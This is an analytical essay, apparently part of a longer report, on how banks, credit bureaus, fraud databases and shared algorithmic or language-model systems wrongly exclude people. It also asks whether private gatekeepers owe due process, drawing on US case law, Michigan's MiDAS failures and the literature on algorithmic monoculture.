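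The largest recent wave of closures came in 2026. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months, and that experts believed banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. A plausible mechanism is the advisory that federal regulators issued on 5 June, following an executive order, which lists warning signs for banks (National Consumer Law Center, 2026). One warning sign is that an applicant without verified lawful immigration status opens an account with an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who can't get a Social Security number.

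The link to immigration policy is still an inference. Berry published on 24 June, less than three weeks after the advisory, so the advisory can't explain closures that came months earlier. Banks may, however, have anticipated it or reacted to other signals. Testing the link would require comparing closure rates for immigrants and citizens with similar account activity, and only the banks and their regulators have the data to do that.

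Complaint counts can be a misleading measure of how often banks close accounts for political reasons. ProPublica reported that a Reuters search of 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts since 2012 found 35 (0.4%) containing terms such as "politics", "conservative" or "Christian". But customers can complain about politics only if they suspect it, and banks don't have to tell them much. Brian Knight, a lawyer at the conservative Alliance Defending Freedom, made this objection in Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). The OCC's later review partly supported him, because it found politically restrictive policies that no complainant could have seen.

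The complaints suggest that few people who lose an account blame politics for it. In Britain, the FCA reviewed a sample of case files and found no closures based on lawful political views, but the records were sometimes too brief to explain the decision.

Outsiders will soon find it harder to repeat a search like Reuters'. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of what happened because they give only one side (Berry 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). These accounts, though one-sided, are where a customer explains that the bank gave no reason, or that the flagged deposit was a tax refund.

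### Errors in credit reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ran the classic study of credit-report errors in 2012. In the study, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three main credit bureaus with a trained helper. When they found a mistake that might affect their credit standing, they disputed it through the ordinary legal process. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, rescored the reports, and the researchers compared the reports before and after the disputes.

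According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, about 26% of the 1,001 participants found at least one possible error that might affect their score. The dispute process confirmed an error for one in five participants, and 5% had errors that could have brought them worse terms on loans or insurance. That 5% is only about 50 people, so even with a perfectly random sample the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower.

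Other figures from the same period look much smaller. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* cites the FTC's finding that 2.2% of reports contained an error that could change the price of credit. It also cites a 2011 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council, in which fewer than 1% of reports led to a dispute and a correction that raised the credit score by 25 points or more.

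The FTC's finding that 2.2% of reports had serious errors is compatible with its finding that 5% of people were affected. Each person has three reports, so 2.2% of people would be affected if every serious error appeared in all three of a person's reports, and 6.6% if each appeared in only one. The reported 5% lies between them, which suggests that most serious errors were not in all three. For a loan applicant, 2.2% is the better guide when the lender checks one bureau, and 5% when it checks all three.

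Both counts measure how errors affect credit scores, not how often they lead to refusals. An error causes a refusal only if it pushes the applicant's score below the lender's cut-off. If the cut-off is 600, an error that takes off 25 points would not stop someone with a true score of 700 from being approved, though it might raise their interest rate. The same error would shut out anyone with a true score between 600 and 624. The same error rate will therefore cause more wrongful refusals at a lender whose applicants cluster near the cut-off, as they often do at lenders that serve people with thin or damaged credit histories.

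*Credit Scores* (2024), a study using Experian's records, found that people with low credit scores wanted to borrow more on credit cards than others did but had far less access to that credit. The gap in access to cards and mortgages between the top and bottom of the score range widened from 2009 to 2016. Much of that gap reflects real differences in risk, so it shows how much a low score limits access to credit, whether or not the score is right.

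Newer surveys report more errors but verify them less. In February 2024 more than 4,000 people completed a survey for Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, and its partner WorkMoney. Of those who managed to check their credit report, 44% found at least one error, according to Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024). Respondents judged for themselves what counted as an error. They had also signed up for a project about credit-report problems, which would tend to attract people who already had such problems, and Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* (2024) says the sample doesn't represent the country. The difference between this 44% and the FTC's 26% therefore doesn't show that credit reports have got worse.

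Complaints are an even poorer guide. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, and those about incorrect information were three and a half times the average of the previous two years. Files can't have become that much less accurate so quickly. One submission can generate complaints against up to four companies, and credit-repair firms and social media personalities encourage people to file. The bureau adds that language models and AI agents are complicating matters further. Even so, companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received. Those cases number in the millions, but many probably concern the same person and the same disputed item.

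In June 2026 the National Consumer Law Center (2026) was still citing error rates from the FTC study, which describes the credit-reporting system as it was fourteen years earlier.

### Identity checks that reject genuine people

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial identity checks, all of which included a face match, on 3,991 people for the US General Services Administration (*A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics*, 2024). In one of the better results, a product wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users, give or take 4.5 points, with no significant differences by age, sex, race or skin tone. At that rate, about 10,500 of every 100,000 honest bank applicants would have to try again or wait for a human reviewer.

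Two of the five products treated every group alike within the margin of error. Another wrongly rejected Black participants, and people with darker skin, more often than others. The researchers knew the right answer for each volunteer, so they could measure this disparity directly. Equal treatment alone is not enough, because a product can treat groups equally and still wrongly reject many people in each one.

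Face-matching software can shut out honest applicants through two kinds of error. A missed match, where it fails to recognise the same person twice, blocks the applicant directly. A false match, where it mistakes two people for the same person, lets an impostor open an account in somebody else's name, and the victim may learn of it only when a lender refuses them over the impostor's debts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2019) compared 189 algorithms. Rates of missed matches usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three, while rates of false matches often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. The groups with the most false matches therefore face a risk of exclusion that doesn't appear in a bank's rejection rates.

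Algorithms have improved greatly since 2019, so those ratios show where to look for disparities rather than how large they are today.

### Fraud flags and language models

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a bank's fraud flags are correct, so estimates of their accuracy rely on indirect evidence. The 2018 industry study of 16 million alerts found that the largest US banks received a response from law enforcement on a median of 4% of the suspicious activity reports they filed. Sanchez-Adams told Congress that the Bank Policy Institute had concluded that 90–95% of the individuals reported were probably innocent.

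If a bank hears nothing back about a report, that doesn't show the customer was innocent, because an investigator can use a report without telling the bank, or never read it. The 4% is better understood as a minimum for the share of reports that proved useful. Even so, filing a report is a poor reason to close an account, since the police usually don't tell the bank that its suspicion was right.

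Banks say that newer models make fewer such mistakes. HSBC reports that the monitoring system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspected financial crime as its older rules, with 60% fewer false positives. HSBC made this comparison itself, but a large gain is believable because the older systems relied on crude rules. At the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, 60% fewer false flags would spare about 30,000 innocent customers, though slightly more than half of the people still flagged would be innocent.

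Language models can absorb associations between race and creditworthiness from their training text. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked models from three leading developers whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher rates, than white applicants with otherwise identical applications. The gap was widest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans.

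Since only race differed between otherwise identical applications, income and debt can't explain the gap, as they might in a comparison of real approval rates. The experiment is weaker evidence of what happens to actual borrowers, because a US lender wouldn't normally tell a model the applicant's race, although a name or an address might suggest it, and developers have since replaced the models with more capable ones. In the experiment, instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. A lender could add that instruction quickly, but it would have to run the same kind of test on its own system to know whether the instruction had worked.

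## How one refusal becomes many

If a bank wrongly turns someone away, they can normally try another. This doesn't help if the next bank finds the first bank's accusation in a shared database, uses the same model, or uses a different model that makes the same mistakes.

### Fraud markers that follow a person

Cifas, a non-profit membership body, runs the UK's National Fraud Database. Its nearly 800 members, including banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms firms, recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026).

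Identity fraud and account takeover made up 72% of the 2025 cases, and the person named in them is usually the victim, not the accused. Most accusations fall under "misuse of facility", where the genuine account holder abuses the account, for example by acting as a money mule. Cifas members recorded more than 106,000 such cases in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, though Cifas attributes part of the overall rise in cases to better reporting. In the first half of 2026, 17% of the people in money-mule cases were under 21, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

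To record a fraud marker, a member needs "clear, relevant and rigorous evidence" for a reasonable suspicion that someone committed or attempted fraud. The marker lasts six years from the date of the report, and the member doesn't have to tell the person about it. The Financial Ombudsman Service applied these rules in *DRN-6094969*, a 2026 decision about Mr O. Halifax had given him a mortgage in June 2024. Months later it rechecked his tax documents, concluded that some had been altered, and recorded a marker in January 2025. Mr O found out only after his application to another lender was delayed. The ombudsman thought Halifax's suspicion was reasonable, and Mr O had declined to supply further documents. But an innocent person could easily also learn of a marker only after a delayed application.

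Cifas tells its members that a marker should prompt extra checks, not automatic refusal. But *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for Which?, reports that many providers are likely to refuse anyway. People with markers can struggle to get a bank account, a mortgage or even a phone contract. The marker doesn't appear on credit reports, so someone who checks only theirs will find nothing wrong and may keep applying. A string of rejected applications then lowers their credit score, which gives lenders outside Cifas a reason to refuse them too.

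There seems to be no published estimate of how many of the accusations are wrong. Cifas told Lipson that the ombudsman overturns very few cases compared with the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. This comparison makes the database look better than it should, because the total includes victims of identity fraud, and people who don't know they have a marker can't complain about it. Tim Thomas, a lawyer who represents people with markers, described one way mistakes arise. Sterling can be hard to obtain in West Africa, so some of his Nigerian clients receive genuine business money through networks of acquaintances. To a bank that sees only the payments, this can look like money laundering.

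US banks use account-screening agencies such as ChexSystems, whose files describe how people handled earlier bank accounts, so a bank may refuse someone over an unpaid overdraft as well as suspected fraud. ChexSystems generally keeps an entry for five years. US law treats it as a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, so a bank that refuses someone because of its report must say so and name the agency. The person can then request the file and dispute it. People in the UK can also ask Cifas for their data, but they first have to suspect that they have a marker. The US files cover less serious problems than Cifas markers do, but applicants are more likely to find out about them.

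### Ten lenders and one model

Shared models can shut people out even when no lender passes on an accusation. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. The chance that all ten refuse the same such applicant depends on how their errors are related.

| How the lenders decide | Sound applicants refused by all ten |
|---|---|
| Ten models with independent errors | 1 in 10 billion |
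| Five lenders share a model, five have independent ones | 1 in 1 million |
| Ten separate models with a common blind spot | about 1 in 190 |
| All ten share one model | 1 in 10 |

If ten lenders each have a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse is 0.1¹⁰. If five of the lenders share a model and so make the same decision, there are only six independent decisions, and the chance rises to 0.1⁶.

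Suppose instead that the ten lenders' models share a blind spot for unusual records, such as the short credit history of a recent immigrant. If 5% of sound applicants have such records, and each lender refuses 80% of them and about 6% of the others, each lender still wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants overall. Even if the models' errors are otherwise independent, all ten lenders will refuse 0.05 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5%, of sound applicants, almost all of whom have unusual records.

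In every row, each lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If a million such applicants each apply to all ten lenders, they receive a million wrongful refusals in total. When the lenders' errors are independent, about 65% of the applicants get at least one refusal, but practically all of them can borrow somewhere. When the lenders share a model, 100,000 people are refused by all ten and the rest get no refusals. A regulator that audited the lenders one at a time would find a 10% error rate at each in both cases and could miss the difference.

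Different lenders may refuse the same person because their automated systems are similar. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, so many buy from the same vendors. Those that build their own still tend to train them on similar data, such as reports from the same credit bureaus.

### "The Algorithmic Leviathan"

In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman explain why they think this pattern matters morally. They first argue that a single firm's arbitrary refusal, meaning one made in a way that serves the firm's own aims badly, usually doesn't wrong anyone. A lender whose model turns away people who would repay loses money, but it had no duty to them to pursue profit efficiently. A lender that refuses people because of their race does wrong them, but it does so by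 discriminating against them rather than by deciding arbitrarily.

This argument is more convincing for a new applicant than for an existing customer. Someone whose wages go into an account has relied on the bank to let them use it, and Creel and Hellman leave open whether reliance can give a person a claim to predictable treatment. Their argument also fits fraud markers poorly, because a false accusation wrongs an innocent person however efficiently the bank's system works overall.

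Creel and Hellman then argue that scale changes things, because if many firms use one system, or systems trained on similar data, the same people will be refused across a whole sector. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this needn't leave more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten candidates will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The employers can't all hire the candidate at the top of a shared list, so most of them have to go further down it. Hedden and Raghavan expect the same of lending, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

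Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate algorithms would let more people through if each firm accepted everyone above a fixed score. That describes most gatekeeping systems better than a fixed number of places does. A bank that closes an innocent person's account doesn't free up a place for someone else, and a lender with a break-even cut-off can approve everyone above it as long as it can raise the money. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film awards, because one actor can win them all. Bank accounts are more like film awards than jobs, since one person can hold several without leaving fewer for others.

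Creel and Hellman argue that excluding people from much of an important area of life needs a moral justification. They expect many moral theories to agree, whether those theories emphasise freedom, what people are able to do, or the position of the worst off. Firms can't justify exclusion by an arbitrary system, because it doesn't even serve their own interests. Those interests can justify exclusion by an accurate system, but they may not be enough if the exclusion is severe.

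One could object that if an applicant is going to default, ten refusals are no more wrong than one. Creel and Hellman can accept this, since they ask only that the refusals be justified, and the risk of default may justify them. That risk is a much weaker reason to refuse someone a basic bank account, which has no overdraft and which people need far more than an extra credit card.

Their remedy uses predictive multiplicity. A firm can pick one of several equally good models at random for each decision, so that the mistakes don't always fall on the same people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much equally good models differ in whom they select for a healthcare programme, and found that the same people still tended to miss out. One reason they give is that biases in the available data can lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky.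 Randomising would therefore help people whom only some models misjudge, but it would do much less for the applicants in the blind-spot example, who need lenders to collect better information about them.

### Do different systems fail the same people?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern *outcome homogenization* and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The measure can be huge even when few people are affected. If five of the ten lenders share a model, for example, it is 10,000, although only one sound applicant in a million is shut out.

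In experiments on three datasets, training models on the same data reliably increased homogenization. Building different systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. Homogenization was consistently greater when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model for each task. How a lender adapts a purchased model may therefore matter as much as whether its competitors bought the same one.

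*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, found the same pattern in commercial systems, and it mostly persisted as the systems improved. Some cases are hard for people too, but in medical images, dermatologists' mistakes only partly predicted where the models failed.

The best evidence from real decisions about people comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to recommend or reject them. The vendor reused each person's results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at several employers.

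Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of these people would have been rejected all four times. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which is only about 20 people. The models disagreed to some extent. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant.

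These figures don't show how many rejections were mistakes. If the games measured anything useful, even very different models would repeatedly reject weaker candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The responses were consistent with each company deciding independently. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing, so they lacked the differences in ability that would make real employers agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the overlap came from the shared vendor. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of lenders, though credit bureaus may have the data for one.

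Using language models from different developers may not keep lenders from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) put the equivalent figure at 87% for legal questions.

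Those percentages don't translate directly to lending. A lender can make only one mistake about a sound applicant, which is to refuse, so two mistaken lenders always agree. The more relevant figure is how often every model is wrong about the same case, which was 1.6% of the time on the Colombian questions. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all miss only about one question in 33,000. Some of the questions every model missed may have a faulty answer key, but 1.6% is about 500 times that rate. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

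Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But the simulation shows that firms using many different models can still all reject the same large group.

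Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. Developers have since released much better models, whose errors may overlap even more if overlap rises with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues found.

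### What firms gain and lose by sharing

A firm can have good reason to adopt a shared model even when the result is worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that the overall result can be worse even if the shared model is more accurate than any firm's own.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant in a large pool is outstanding. Each firm's private method identifies her 50% of the time, independently of the other's, while a shared tool identifies her 70% of the time. The firms choose in random order. If both use private methods, one of them hires her 75% of the time, because the second firm may identify her when the first misses her. This falls to 70% if both use the shared tool, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. Yet each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the shared tool, whatever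 its rival does. For example, if its rival uses the tool, a firm hires her 35% of the time with the tool and 32.5% without it.

Sharing an algorithm can benefit applicants too. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show that when firms compete to fill a fixed number of places, a common algorithm gets more applicants their first choice, because successful applicants receive offers from every firm and can choose among them. This doesn't help someone with no offers, and it depends on there being a fixed number of places, which is true of hiring but not of bank accounts.

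Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a shared algorithm may be that it learns too little. If lenders use different models, one may lend to people another refused, and their repayments can then correct the estimate that led to the refusal. If every lender uses the same model, nobody makes those loans. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple choice between two options, and suggest that combining many models into one could recover much of the lost information. They doubt this would always be practical. The poor results of voting on the Colombian questions also suggest that combining models won't work well if they make the same mistakes.

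The case for sharing is much stronger for fraud. Suppose ten banks each fail to spot 10% of fraudsters. If their misses are independent, a fraudster who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting an account, compared with 10% if the banks share a model. A shared fraud marker can reduce the chance further, because when one bank catches a fraudster, all the others are warned. Cifas estimates that its services, which include more than the markers, helped members prevent over £2.4 billion of fraud losses in 2025. Lipson also accepts that most markers are correct and stop scammers from moving to a new provider.

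Lenders have less need for a common judgment about whether someone will repay. They need to know what an applicant already owes, but they can get that from a shared record of debts and still reach different conclusions.

Whether one fraud marker leads to many refusals depends largely on whether firms follow Cifas's guidance to treat it as a reason to investigate. If ten banks automatically refuse everyone with a marker, they will all refuse an innocent person who has one. If each bank investigates independently and clears 80% of innocent applicants, all ten will refuse only about one innocent person in ten million. The real figure would be higher, because the banks would often see the same documents, and fraudsters would also get ten chances to deceive a bank. Even so, an innocent person needs only one bank to investigate properly.

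## Due process, and whether private companies owe it

*Due process* is the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. At minimum, the person gets notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. In the United States, this duty comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bind governments but generally not companies. An American bank that closes an account on suspicion therefore doesn't normally owe the customer constitutional due process. Whether it owes something similar depends on the purpose of the procedure, which courts worked out largely in cases about people losing public benefits.

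### What a fair hearing includes

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. The notice stated the reasons, and recipients could reply in writing to a more senior official, but they could get a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped. One recipient, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, apparently without determining whether he used drugs.

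In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. The Court reasoned that stopping payments during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live", and that someone searching for food and rent would struggle to contest the decision. The hearing didn't have to resemble a trial, but recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could find one. The decision-maker had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the original decision.

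Six years later the Court required less for disability benefits. The agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and an independent one, told him its provisional view and invited more evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the justices found this sufficient without a hearing before the payments stopped. They weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
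2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court thought wrongly stopping them would usually do less harm than wrongly stopping welfare. Most disability disputes are also better settled by medical reports than by oral testimony. Eldridge could still have a full hearing later, and would receive the benefits he had missed if he won.

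The judge and economist Richard Posner describes the *Mathews* test as minimising the combined cost of mistakes and of the procedures that prevent them. On that reading, an additional safeguard is worthwhile when

Δ × H > C,

where Δ is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, H is the harm a mistake does, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Courts rarely put numbers on these. The formula also leaves out any value in being heard that doesn't depend on changing the result, which many people would count as part of fairness.

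Between those two cases and the details of any particular hearing stands a list that lawyers still use. In a 1975 article, "Some Kind of Hearing", the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly set out the elements of a fair hearing roughly in order of importance:

1. an unbiased tribunal
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
3. an opportunity to argue against it
4. a right to present evidence and call witnesses
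5. a right to know the opposing evidence
6. a right to cross-examine opposing witnesses
7. a decision based only on the evidence presented
8. an opportunity to have a lawyer
9. a record of the evidence
10. written findings and reasons.

Not every case requires all ten. The order is useful for private gatekeepers because the first three items are fairly cheap, while lawyers and cross-examination can make a small dispute cost more than it is worth.

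### A frozen account and a declined card

The *Mathews* factors can be applied to a bank if the bank's costs and the interests of fraud victims replace the government's interest.

| | Frozen current account | Declined card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Wages, rent and every other payment, perhaps for weeks | One purchase, often possible another way |
| Risk of error and value of more process | High risk, and an invoice or a call to the sender may settle the matter | High risk, but the customer can often settle it by confirming the payment |
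| Cost and competing interests | Staff time, and stolen money that could leave in minutes | A decision needed in seconds, on a huge number of payments |
| Suitable process | Immediate hold, then a prompt human hearing | Automated confirmation, with staff available if it fails |

Suppose a wrongful freeze costs a customer £40 a day, and the bank normally takes ten days to clear an innocent person. A same-day call costs the bank £10 and clears half of the innocent customers at once. If 73% of flagged accounts are innocent, as in the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, each call saves customers £146 on average (0.73 × 0.5 × £400). If a declined purchase costs an honest customer £2 in inconvenience, a £10 call isn't worth making even if it always works, but a text message costing a few pence probably is worth sending.

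The timing differs from *Goldberg* because a fraudster who received notice of a hearing would empty the account. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in that case that officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as when a city seizes food unfit to eat. A sudden freeze fits this exception, but once the bank has secured the money, the emergency no longer justifies delaying the hearing. The bank can often keep holding a disputed payment while releasing enough undisputed money for food and rent. If it then wants to close the account, it can hear the customer before deciding.

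Repeated payment declines call for more process than a single one. One declined purchase does little harm, but the repeated holds on payments to Mrs R's company were together closer to a freeze. A bank that treats each flag as a new and minor event will underestimate the harm to someone its system flags repeatedly.

### What changes when software decides

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how automated benefit systems in the United States undermined these protections. Some cut people off without notice. Others sent notices but kept no *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct the decision. In Colorado, software prompted caseworkers to ask homeless applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars, a question that neither federal nor state policy called for. Programmers can make new rules this way without meaning to.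 *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributes most of the erroneous rules in such systems to mistakes and inattention.

A hearing may not correct these errors, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. American courts disqualify an officer who has a financial stake in a case or a personal connection to a party, but Citron points out that they don't disqualify one for being inclined to trust software.

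Her most original argument concerns cost. Suppose an expert would charge £50,000 to find a fault in a bank's software, and each wrongful freeze does £300 of harm. In one customer's case, the expert is absurdly expensive. But if the fault freezes 2,000 innocent accounts a year, finding it prevents £600,000 of harm in the first year alone. A court that applies *Mathews* to a single case counts the whole cost of the expert and almost none of the benefit. The comparison should be between the cost of finding the fault, F, and the harm across all N affected cases:

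F < N × Δ × H.

This works best for a hand-written rule, which a programmer can correct once. A trained fraud model may have no single faulty rule, and the bank may have to repeat the check when it retrains the model to keep up with criminals' changing methods. Even then, a complaint can help people who never complained, so a bank that treats each successful appeal as a one-off refund wastes much of what it has learned.

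A bank notices the fraud its system misses, but it can profit from the system even if most of the people it flags are honest, as long as few of them leave or complain. Citron is therefore too optimistic when she assumes that a company would probably discard software that regularly erred in predicting credit card fraud. She does see that the government may learn from missed threats but not from false alarms with its No Fly list. Officials might study the software if it let a terrorist board a plane, but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old.

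Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extend the argument to private credit scoring. They concede that FICO and the credit bureaus don't owe constitutional due process under current law, but argue that values such as accuracy, participation and accountability should still shape regulation. Their proposals vary with the stage of scoring. People should be able to inspect and correct their data, and learn when a firm passes their score to someone else. Regulators should be able to test the scoring system, in private if it contains genuine trade secrets. Licensing and audits would apply in settings such as employment and insurance. This is more practical than a hearing for every score, because people can recognise a false debt in their own file but can't easily tell whether a model treats thousands of people fairly.

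They also argue that a score can help cause what it predicts. A borrower with a low score pays more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The argument strengthens the case for testing scores, although it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants reported with their employers' records and could find fraud, set the penalty and start collection without a person reviewing the case.

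One of the software's methods spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software would treat them as earning about $460 every week, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no income. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud by default. Michigan demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

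The agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Software alone had made about 40,200 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. In an earlier review of about 22,400 automated findings, 93% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,600 findings, and 44% of those were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for findings of fraud. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure by how much.

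MiDAS failed to provide several of the protections at the top of Friendly's list. Many people never saw the notice, those who did often couldn't tell what they were accused of, and no neutral person considered their answer before the state began taking money. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed due process claims against agency officials to proceed, holding that the right to notice and a hearing before such a seizure was already clearly established. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state for violating the state constitution. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million, on top of about $21 million it had already refunded.

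The customers whose accounts Wells Fargo wrongly froze or closed had no comparable constitutional claim, because Wells Fargo is a private company. They received compensation through the CFPB, which could act under consumer protection law, but no customer could require it to step in.

### The case for a private duty

The argument that private gatekeepers should nevertheless provide fair procedures has four premises:

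1. People need the service to take part in economic life.
2. Someone whom one operator shuts out can't realistically go elsewhere.
3. The state compels or encourages the screening.
4. Mistakes fall on people who can't prevent them.

If all four premises are true, the operator has power over something essential, the affected person can't escape that power, and public policy helped create it. The operator should then give the person a fair chance to correct a mistake. The premises can be true to different degrees, and the strength of the duty varies with them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from existing consumer law, people's reliance on these services, and the value to companies of discovering their own errors.

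### Necessary services and freedom of contract

The first premise is easiest to defend for a current account. The FCA calls payment accounts a necessary part of daily life for individuals and businesses. Most people can manage without a particular credit card, and a lender that refuses to risk its own money on an applicant takes away nothing they already had. A marketplace account is somewhere between the two. A hobbyist can do without one, but a trader who sells only through Amazon may lose their entire business if it is closed.

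The argument from freedom of contract is that a company should be as free to end the relationship as the customer, who chose the company, accepted its terms and can leave at any time. Those terms may settle the dispute. In *DRN-6097245*, the Financial Ombudsman Service rejected a seller's complaint about Amazon's UK payments company, noting that the user agreement gave the company broad discretion to restrict transactions.

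This is a good argument for letting companies choose their standards, but a weaker one for letting them apply those standards to the wrong person. A bank that refuses customers who commit fraud gains nothing it is entitled to by mistakenly closing an honest customer's account. Also, few customers can negotiate the terms.

The California Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000). MetLife had removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician with more than 35 years' experience, from its lists of preferred doctors. The contract let either side leave on 30 days' notice, with or without cause. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife said his malpractice record exceeded its limits of two lawsuits or $50,000 in payouts. Patients had sued him four times, dropping three of the claims and settling the fourth for $713,000.

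By four votes to three, the court held that the "without cause" clause could not remove a right to fair procedure if Potvin had one. California judges had recognised such rights against some private organisations, including trade unions and professional associations, since the nineteenth century. English judges had also applied fair-hearing rules to clubs and trade associations. An insurer subject to the duty could still remove doctors for business reasons, but the decision had to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair". A bank bound by the same rule could still drop customers for sound reasons.

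### Competition and the next bank

Potvin had that right only if the second premise held. The California Supreme Court said an insurer owes fair procedure only if removal from its list would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in an area. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether MetLife had that much power. Potvin said he had to tell other insurers about the removal, and that they then dropped him too.

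His account resembles what happens to someone with a fraud marker. Other banks can see the marker, so the bank that records it has more power over the customer than its market share suggests. It should therefore have to hear the customer's side before recording the marker or very soon afterwards.

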